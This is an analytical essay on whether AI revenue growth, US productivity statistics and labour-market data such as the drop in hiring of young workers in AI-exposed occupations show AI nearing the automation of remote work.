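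Anthropic's revenue has so far matched the first year of this forecast almost exactly. To stay on track, the company needs a run-rate of about $100 billion at the end of December, which requires growth of about 11% a month from its October level. It grew 14% in October. Reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 looks much harder. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, it would not get there until about the middle of 2028. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the window in step 3 would extend into 2031.

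A simpler method is to extrapolate the whole industry's revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Some forecasters did this in December 2025 and got a date in the early 2030s. A calculation by You and Bye in August gave about the same date. If the two leading companies kept tripling their revenue every year, they would match the size of today's world economy in six years. You and Bye called this very naive, but it does show that by 2032 either growth will have slowed a great deal or AI will have remade the economy.

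Critics call this kind of argument circular. An AI company could earn $10 trillion a year only if its AI did a large part of the world's work, so anyone who predicts such revenue has already assumed that such AI is coming. One critic compared it to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that has doubled in size within a few weeks. If the trend continued, the puppy would soon be larger than any dog has ever been. Only a mutant could grow that large, but nobody concludes from the puppy's early growth that it is one.

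This objection is fair only for the last part of the curve, because revenue could rise a long way without much better AI. You and Bye thought that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion in the next year and AI then stopped improving, the industry would still eventually earn a trillion dollars a year. So a forecaster can predict growth up to about that level without assuming AGI, and can learn something from whether it happens on time. Past sales give much less reason to expect a tenfold rise beyond that. Predicting that rise requires separate evidence that AI will soon be able to do most jobs, and such evidence would support a short timeline on its own.

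Yarrow Bouchard raised a broader objection in the discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Almost any young industry would outgrow the world economy if its early growth continued forever, Bouchard wrote, so an extrapolation is worthless without an explanation of what causes the growth. The same objection applies to Erdil, who expects AI's growth to slow because growth slowed in other industries. This assumes that AI resembles those industries, but none of them sold a product that might one day do every job. A forecaster's choice of q largely reflects what they already believe about AI.

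In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo and two colleagues tried to explain revenue growth by basing their forecast on the ability of AI models instead of on time alone. The leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model ability, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. Forecast revenue therefore grows more slowly if a shortage of data centres slows the improvement of models, and faster if AI speeds up AI research.

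They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when AI could replace all its programmers. Their median estimate of current growth was five- to sevenfold a year, because they expected the tenfold pace to end soon. But they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work. A model can become better at programming without its maker's sales rising in proportion, for example if the company shifts computing power from customers to its own research.

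### Are there enough chips?

A company that sells AI needs computing power to run it. Its revenue can therefore be split into three factors:

revenue = the world's AI computing capacity × the company's share of it × revenue per unit of computing.

Capacity, the first factor, cannot grow tenfold a year. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that it roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. Any revenue growth above that rate has to come from the other two factors.

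A single company can still gain a lot by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. One of them could therefore triple its share, but all five could not do so if together they already use more than a third. The argument from tenfold growth is thus more plausible for Anthropic over a year or two than for the industry.

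Anthropic's contracts give a rough test of whether its revenue growth can continue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, but that only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue grew tenfold over those twelve months, Anthropic would take in about $280 billion, four times what it has committed to pay in that period. In the third quarter, its revenue and total operating expenses were almost equal. To grow that fast, Anthropic would have to buy far more computing than it has arranged so far, or earn far more from each chip.

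AI companies can buy more computing capacity at short notice, but at a higher price. Anthropic did so in the third quarter and gave the higher price as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The shortage of chips has therefore started to cut into profits, although revenue still grew by nearly half.

Sceptics made the same objection at the start of 2026, arguing that Anthropic could grow tenfold that year only by earning more per unit of computing, and doubting that it could keep doing so. Its revenue run-rate then more than tripled in three months, faster than anyone builds data centres. Revenue per unit of computing is evidently not fixed, at least for one company. The objection is stronger against another two years of tenfold growth, because a company cannot keep tripling its share of the world's computing.

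If AI became able to replace office workers outright, revenue per chip could rise quickly. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing. If one such chip could do the job of a bookkeeper who earns $60,000, firms would bid its rental price much closer to that salary, unless chips were so plentiful that their owners undercut one another. A shortage of chips would limit how many bookkeepers AI could replace, but it would also make each chip more valuable, so revenue could grow several times faster than computing capacity for a while.

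### What Erdil and *AI 2027* expected

Nvidia's sales have already ruled out the linear curve, one of Erdil's three. That curve allowed for annualized sales to grow by $20 billion a quarter, but in the year to October 2026 they grew by about $59 billion a quarter, from $228 billion to $463 billion.

Nvidia's revenue has also grown faster than on Erdil's middle curve. Revenue has more than doubled since he wrote, so on that curve growth should have slowed from 100% a year to about 60% or less. Instead, Nvidia's revenue grew by 103%. That matches his fastest curve, on which revenue doubles roughly once a year and reaches $20 trillion in 2032 or 2033. Erdil wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and a year and a half of such growth does not prove him wrong.

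Nvidia expects its growth to slow to about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That rate corresponds to a q of roughly 0.8, between Erdil's fastest curve and his middle one. For the current quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the current quarter has an extra week. Over the usual thirteen weeks, revenue would be about $121 billion, an increase of only 4%.

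By the slowdown formula, Nvidia's revenue would grow from its present level to $20 trillion in about 5 years at a constant growth rate, 14 years on the middle curve and 41 years with linear growth. The middle result falls in 2040, which is also the median date for full automation that Erdil gave in November 2026, though the match may be a coincidence.

Erdil's forecast for revenue per chip has held up better. In 2025 he observed that it had stayed at about $10,000 a year since the release of ChatGPT, even though models had improved dramatically, so all the revenue growth had come from running more chips. He saw no reason for a large increase before AI automated much of the economy, and said that a fall by 2030 would not surprise him. Exponential View's figure of 35% revenue growth a quarter means that revenue multiplies by 3.3 each year, while computing capacity was growing slightly more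 than threefold. Revenue per chip has therefore probably risen by no more than about 10% a year. The comparison is rough because the capacity estimates stop at the end of 2025, but an increase of several times would still be apparent.

Erdil thought that flat revenue per chip partly explained why OpenAI did not expect to generate cash until 2029. OpenAI is still far from doing so, and its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter exceeded its revenue. But Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. A leading laboratory can evidently cover its running costs much earlier than one would expect from Erdil's reasoning, even if the industry's revenue per chip has hardly changed.

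*AI 2027* also contains a revenue forecast, which was less dramatic than the rest of the story. It started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and projected that the leading company's revenue would roughly triple each year, with some slowdown. Tripling from $4 billion gives $36 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. A supporting analysis described how the story's fictional company, OpenBrain, could reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue needs to grow by less than a quarter to reach that level.

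Present AI revenue isn't evidence against *AI 2027*, because someone who believed the scenario in April 2025 should have expected the leading company to earn about as much as it does now, or slightly less. The gap between AI revenue and the world's wages is still evidence against the view that AI can already do most remote work, but *AI 2027* didn't predict that it could by 2026. Revenue has kept up with the scenario better than most other measures. Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged in August that events overall were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The largest shortfalls were in public attention to AI and in how much AI speeds up AI research. They now think they overestimated the starting level of that speedup. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027.

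## Do productivity statistics show AI, and what do they miss?

National economies are so large that AI can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year while barely changing their productivity. The size of the change depends on how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much it saves on that work. A rule based on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten combines the two:

gain in output ≈ share of total spending affected × fraction of the cost saved.

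At the bookkeeping firm, AI cut the cost of preparing the same tax returns by 10%, from $800,000 to $720,000. If such firms made up 1% of the economy and all of them cut costs by 10%, national output would rise by about 0.1%, because the freed people and equipment could produce something else. Cost here means the resources the work uses up, so any extra profit for the AI company counts as part of the gain.

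Current use of AI implies a gain in output of perhaps 1%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 3,000 US residents in December 2025 and found that employees used generative AI at work for around 1.8 hours a week. Suppose the same work would have taken them 2.4 hours without it. Those 2.4 hours are 6% of a 40-hour week, and since wages make up about 60% of US output, they correspond to 3.6% of output. Saving a quarter of that labor cost raises output by 0.9%, or 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years between ChatGPT's release and the survey. The gain is smaller if workers spend some of the saved time on longer breaks.

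Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used Hulten's rule to estimate that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over the next ten years. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), he limited the gain to the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do, and he separated tasks with objectively checkable results from harder ones that require judgement in context. Yotzov and colleagues contrast his estimate with a 2023 forecast by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in total. Acemoglu's figure would follow if AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 13%. A 16% gain would require something like a 40% cut in the cost of 40% of all work.

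The rule also gives a rough idea of how the automation of remote work would show up in the statistics once firms had adopted it. By Dingel and Neiman's count, pay for jobs that people can do from home equals 27.6% of US output.

| Share of US remote work that AI does | Gain in output if AI halves the cost | Gain in output if AI saves 90% of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
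| 100% | 14% | 25% |

Hulten's rule is accurate only for small changes. The bottom row is too low because buyers would use more of the cheaper work. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume, a 90% saving on all remote work would raise output by about 50%. Spread over five years, that would add roughly eight percentage points to annual growth, which would be obvious. If AI took over a tenth of remote work in the same period, annual growth would rise by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is hard to detect.

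AI revenue leads to a similar expectation. Customers are paying nearly $200 billion a year for AI, or just under 0.2% of world output. If AI is worth three times what they pay, it adds about 0.5% to output, and if it is worth ten times as much, it adds 1.7%. Revenue has roughly tripled in a year, so more than two-thirds of that gain came in the past year. At three times revenue, AI would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to the past year's growth. Modest productivity growth is therefore consistent with fast-rising AI revenue, and will remain so until revenue is several times higher.

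### The US record

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table's long-run average comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and its figure for the internet boom comes from a brief by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US policy organisation.

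| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but only at about its average pace since the Second World War. The 3.6% for the latest quarter means little, because quarterly figures vary widely. Growth was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau also revises these figures, and it raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

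Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. He doubts that AI alone started it, and points out that Americans had begun changing jobs and founding businesses more often during the pandemic. AI may be contributing now. If growth stays at 2.2% for a decade instead of 1.5%, GDP per person will end up about 7% higher. That is substantial, but earlier technologies of this importance added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two.

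Even if AI caused the entire speed-up, it would have raised output by only about 3% in four years. By Hulten's rule, AI would have that effect if it did between a tenth and a fifth of remote work. The productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI does not yet do most remote work in practice, but they cannot show whether it does 1% or 10%.

US productivity growth also puts a rough limit on how much buyers gain from AI beyond what they pay. If half of the world's spending on AI is American, US spending rose by about $70 billion in the past year. If AI were worth ten times its price, that increase would have added $700 billion in value, or 2.3% of a $30 trillion GDP, which is more than the whole year's productivity growth. So AI companies probably collect more than a tenth of the value their products create, unless much of that value is missing from GDP or buyers have yet to benefit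 from what they bought.

### Comparing industries and firms

If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it more should be improving faster. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tested this in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* by comparing output per hour in each US industry with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Across all industries, productivity grew by about 2.5% a year between mid-2022 and mid-2025, up from 1.2% in the 2010s. From late 2023 onwards, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher.

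That is too large to be the effect of AI alone. The line Çakır Melek and Miller fitted to the data implies that productivity in an industry with no AI users would have grown by only 0.8% a year. If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for about two-thirds of the economy's productivity growth, at a time when most firms used it lightly or not at all. More likely, industries that were already improving quickly also took up AI first. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that causation can run both ways.

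AI use accounted for only 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, and only 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national speed-up, which also depends on the industry's size. Manufacturing added more than the information sector, although fewer manufacturers use AI. The weakest industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, contributed nothing on balance.

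Syverson made a similar comparison for broader sectors, using changes between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. He also found larger improvements where more firms used AI, but could not rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Leaving retail out more than doubles the strength of the relationship, but he acknowledges that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is risky when there are so few sectors.

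Executives report much smaller gains than the industry data might suggest. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, with the help of three central banks. Of those surveyed, 89% said that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee in the past three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Americans expected the most, 2.3%.

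The 0.29% may be somewhat too low. Executives had to choose between no effect, a change of less than 5% and a larger one, which the researchers counted as 0%, 2.5% and 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% could easily have answered "no effect". If all 89% who gave that answer had gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%, close to the 0.9% estimated above from the hours employees spend using AI.

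A survey by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and Duke University produced higher figures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 financial executives in the United States how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the second change from the first gave a 0.6% gain in revenue per employee for 2025. The executives' forecasts implied another 1.8% for 2026, and more than 2% in finance and highly skilled services.

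Even these figures may overstate the benefit to the economy. Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that wanted AI mainly for developing products or reaching customers, but no reliable link between gains and wanting AI to cut costs. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor earns more per employee, but the competitor earns less, and total output may be unchanged.

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measured how many people with AI skills each firm employed instead of relying on executives' opinions. Long (2026) summarises the results for 2018 to 2024 in *Fact of the Week*. At firms where the share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more (a measure of how much firms differ), sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points over the six years and total factor productivity by 7.5, or roughly one point a year. Babina and colleagues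 found no such relationship for the previous decade.

They attribute the gains to what they call organisation capital, the knowledge of how to produce efficiently that a firm builds up through experience. Using job descriptions, they classed 58% of AI jobs as creating such knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs. The results hold after allowing for earlier productivity trends, offshoring and the pandemic.

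Of these five studies, theirs gives the strongest evidence that AI can raise productivity across a whole firm, but it reveals little about the national effect. Most firms that use AI buy it from others and employ few specialists. Much of the study period also came before ChatGPT, when firms mostly used AI to forecast demand or detect fraud. Babina (2026) warns in a review of the field, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, that some datasets measure the invention of AI and others its use, and that the two kinds can lead to different conclusions.

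### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone ever benefits from the AI that runs in it. Strong GDP growth during an investment boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is useful.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, estimates that spending on AI software, data centres, power and computers added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2.1% total, as Axios reported in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.8% that quarter.

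Estimates of the boom's contribution vary, mainly because the United States imports much of the equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. Net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 percentage points off growth in the first quarter, according to Axios. James Knightley of the bank ING calculated that technology investment equaled half of US growth in the year to the second quarter, but that figure ignores imports and includes computing equipment unrelated to AI.

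The boom may also raise labour productivity without making AI's customers any more efficient. Nvidia earns far more per employee than the average company, so average output per hour can rise when firms like it produce a larger share of the economy's output. Some of the industry data fit this explanation. Çakır Melek and Miller found that, within the information sector, data processing and hosting contributed more than before, while broadcasting and telecommunications contributed less. Computer systems design also did well. The industries that did well use a lot of AI, but they also sell the computing services other companies need for it.

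The surveys of executives are a better guide to what AI does for its users. At the typical firm that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed, extra equipment and other capital accounted for only about 15% of the expected productivity gain. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and greater efficiency contributed about equally, because firms bought their own machines. Most firms now subscribe to AI, while a few large technology companies pay for the data centres.

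### The productivity J-curve

Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They train staff and redesign procedures. National statistics include the cost of this work but usually not what it creates. Suppose two of the ten bookkeepers spend a year redesigning the office around AI. The other eight prepare 8,000 tax returns, so the firm's output falls from 0.5 to 0.4 returns per hour worked, a drop of 20%. If the firm had paid two builders to extend the office instead, statisticians would have counted the extension as output. They do not count the redesign, although it may be just as valuable.

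Once the redesign is finished, all ten bookkeepers go back to their usual work and prepare 12,500 returns a year, or 0.625 per hour. Measured labour productivity is now 56% above its low point but only 25% above its original level. Measured total factor productivity is now too high, because statisticians leave the redesign out of the firm's capital. Economists call this dip and then steep rise the productivity J-curve.

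Syverson, who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, writes that for earlier technologies, official statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, by more than 10% in total. If AI followed the same path, true productivity growth might be about one percentage point a year higher than the official figure. US productivity would then be growing at around 3% a year, as in the internet boom. AI could therefore be having an effect even if measured growth were slow, but an error of this size could not hide the automation of all remote work.

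Official statistics understate productivity growth only while the share of output that goes into reorganising keeps rising. Suppose again that American spending on AI has grown by $70 billion in a year. If firms spend three dollars on reorganising for every dollar they spend on AI, their unrecorded investment has grown by $210 billion, and official growth is about 0.7 percentage points too low. If they spend ten dollars for every dollar on AI, it is 2.3 points too low.

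The higher figure seems implausible for most firms. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the typical firm planned to spend about $260 to $360 per employee on AI in 2026. Ten times as much would be around $3,000 per employee, or roughly two weeks' pay. The executives described no spending on that scale, and most of their AI spending went on subscriptions, other services and training.

The executives' answers contain a possible sign of a J-curve. When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker, executives reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. In every sector, the direct estimates for 2025 were close to the gains implied by the forecasts for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think the work has already become more efficient and revenue will follow. The executives could also be too optimistic about AI. Checking whether revenue per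 employee rose by 1.8% in 2026 would help settle this.

Some dips in measured productivity are real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Factories became less productive at first after introducing AI, and those that got through this period later grew faster. The early losses came partly from real disruption, including a build-up of half-finished goods. In such cases, the official figures correctly show a fall in productivity and miss no current benefit from AI, though they reveal little about its eventual benefits.

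### Free and cheaper services

GDP is based on what people pay, so it leaves out most of the value of free services. Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday adds nothing to GDP, apart from any advertising revenue. This omission is probably small. If 200 million Americans would each pay $500 a year to keep the free AI they use, the missing value is $100 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Much of the missing value also comes from help with hobbies and homework, which has little bearing on whether AI can do paid jobs.

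The omission matters more when free or very cheap AI replaces something people used to buy. A family that once paid $200 to have its documents translated may now use a chatbot. Spending on translation falls by $200, although the family still gets its translation. Real output does not fall if statisticians treat this as a drop in the price of translation, but if they treat the chatbot as an unrelated new product, they record only the lost sale.

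Hulten's rule limits how large a gain can go unmeasured this way. If a service that used to make up 1% of GDP became free and statisticians missed the fall in price entirely, the unmeasured gain would be about 1% of GDP, or somewhat more because people would use the service more. For a gain of 10% to go unmeasured, industries that used to make up about a tenth of the economy would have to lose nearly all their sales, and the business closures would be easy to see even if the gain were missing from GDP.

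Errors of this kind matter less when businesses buy the AI. Statisticians treat a law firm's translation costs as an input and subtract them from the value of what the firm sells. If translation becomes cheaper and the firm can handle more cases with the same staff, the improvement appears in its output, even if statisticians mismeasure the price of AI.

### Can GDP growth stay slow under full automation?

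The economist Philip Trammell goes further and argues that even full automation need not raise GDP growth, because of how statisticians calculate it. They weight the growth in each good's quantity by that good's share of spending. If people spend most of their money on things whose production is not improving, GDP growth is slow however fast the production of everything else expands.

His example begins with an economy that makes only one good, and makes 2% more of it each year. Each time the quantity doubles, an additional unit is worth half as much to people. Then an invention automates all production and also makes a new good possible, whose value per unit never declines. The example continues in two stages:

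1. For fourteen years, the economy's capacity to make both goods grows at a continuously compounded rate of 30% a year. People already have enough of the old good, so they use all the extra capacity for the new one. By the end, the economy produces 67 times as much as at the start, and the old good accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending.
2. From then on, output of the old good doubles every year, while production of the new good stops improving. The old good's share of spending stays at one sixty-seventh, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year.

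Measured growth ends up lower than the 2% before automation. Without the new good, measured growth would have reached 100% a year, yet people are much better off having the good. This resembles a familiar problem in economics, in which industries that improve slowly come to dominate spending and hold back growth. Trammell adds that new goods can cause this problem even once machines make all the old goods.

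In principle, the hidden effect has no upper limit, but GDP in this example grows explosively for fourteen years after full automation, which everyone would notice. Trammell suggests that a steady supply of further new goods, each slow to improve at first, could keep growth low throughout. This requires people to stop wanting more of the old goods very quickly and to switch almost all their spending to the latest one. One critic replied that the slowdown comes from these assumed tastes, not from automation, and saw little reason to expect such tastes to matter more with AI than with earlier technologies.

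Trammell argues that forecasters should be less sure that full automation would show up in GDP. He still thinks that sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not eventually push growth in world output above 10% a year.

The argument explains almost nothing about the 2026 figures, because it applies only once consumers have moved most of their spending to goods that hardly existed a few years ago. They still spend most of it on housing, health care, food and transport.

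Trammell's argument also applies much more to GDP growth than to revenue. In his example, machines make both goods, so almost everything consumers spend would go to the owners of the machines, even in years when GDP grows by 1.5%. Someone who accepts his argument has less reason to expect measured output to explode, but should still expect the owners of AI and robots to collect a very large share of world income.

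## Do jobs and wages show AI replacing people?

In one respect, employment is a more direct test than GDP. Once AI can do everything a bookkeeper does for less money, a firm that uses it has no reason to employ bookkeepers. Their jobs then disappear from payroll records, even if statisticians misjudge the value of the bookkeeping. Job counts also cover single occupations. If every bookkeeping firm saved 10% by letting two of its ten bookkeepers go, the saving would hardly show up in national output, but the number of bookkeepers employed at these firms would fall by 20%.

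As long as AI can do only part of a job, however, employment could rise or fall. In the example, AI cuts the time needed for a tax return from 2 hours to 1.6. If the firm still prepares 10,000 returns a year, it needs eight bookkeepers instead of ten. If it passes its 10% saving on to clients, and each 1% price cut brings in 1% more business, it sells about 11% more returns and needs nine bookkeepers. If clients responded a little more than twice as strongly, it would sell 25% more returns and keep all ten. With an even stronger response, it would hire more.

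Under full automation, extra business would create work only for machines, so steady employment is good evidence that firms are not yet using AI that can do whole jobs. It is weaker evidence about how close such AI is.

### The whole labour market

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. If all of those people had still been looking, the rate would have been about 4.6%. This is an upper limit, because many of them probably retired or left for reasons unrelated to AI.

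US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The largest losses were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transport and warehousing and 12,000 in government. AI can do little of the work in hotels, restaurants and warehouses. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. Neither explanation for the weak hiring in CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) involves AI. The article linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, while one economist it quoted thought employers had run out of idle people to hire.

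An earlier study by the Budget Lab at Yale looked for changes in the mix of occupations over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises the results, which showed a broadly stable labour market. The data end in the summer of 2025, before coding agents became widespread, and a measure of the whole workforce can easily miss a large change in a small group.

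### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing people comes from workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take over.

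| Employees in the sample | Change in number, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | about +4% |
| All employees | about +6% |

There are 19% fewer young workers in exposed occupations than there would be if their numbers had grown as fast as those of other young workers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

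Even a gap this large amounts to only about 1% of the jobs in the sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Firms might hire this way if they found that AI could do a beginner's tasks but still needed their experienced staff. A reluctance to hire for some other reason would have the same effect, because people starting their careers depend most on new openings.

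Brynjolfsson and colleagues found more specific evidence by examining how people use AI. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the AI substitutes for the user's work or complements it. In occupations where substituting use was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect was smaller for older workers. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

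The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, where employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 19%. But those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

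| Allowing for differences in | Gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The jobs they affect most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss harm that the 2022 increases did to office work.

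Overhiring by technology firms does not explain much either, since the results hardly change without those firms or without computer occupations. The pandemic did lift the most exposed occupations generally. Compared with the least exposed, they gained about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which were lost by late 2022, could be a return to normal, but the other 17 came afterwards.

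However, AI cannot have caused all of the trouble. Researchers examined millions of LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT was released. Whatever caused that early decline may still be having an effect.

Offshoring is harder to test. Firms that learned to manage staff remotely during the pandemic could have moved junior work to cheaper countries, and the jobs easiest to move are often those most exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed occupations that must be done on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which suggests that offshoring is not the whole explanation. They acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more of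 the link between AI exposure and weak hiring.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Which figure better estimates AI's effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged students' schooling, or demand for graduates fell for some reason unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is better. But AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks and lectures, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect and the larger figure is better.

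The gap may also be much smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was only 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows that young workers' employment grew faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found similar jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, in which case their jobs moved rather than disappeared.

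AI probably accounts for part of the decline in junior hiring, at least in office industries. The way the decline varies with workers' age and the type of AI use is hard to explain otherwise. But nobody has yet measured how much of the decline is due to AI.

### Graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, looks for an effect by comparing degree subjects. It scores each subject's exposure to AI using the jobs its earlier graduates took, so the scores do not change when new graduates react to AI by choosing different work. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because some went into lower-paying industries.

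The drop in earnings matters because a job count would miss it, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is still employed. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree has risen slightly in three years but is still lower than in 2017. Both results could be correct, because graduates in exposed subjects can fall behind other graduates while the average changes little.

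### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, which fits the ADP data.

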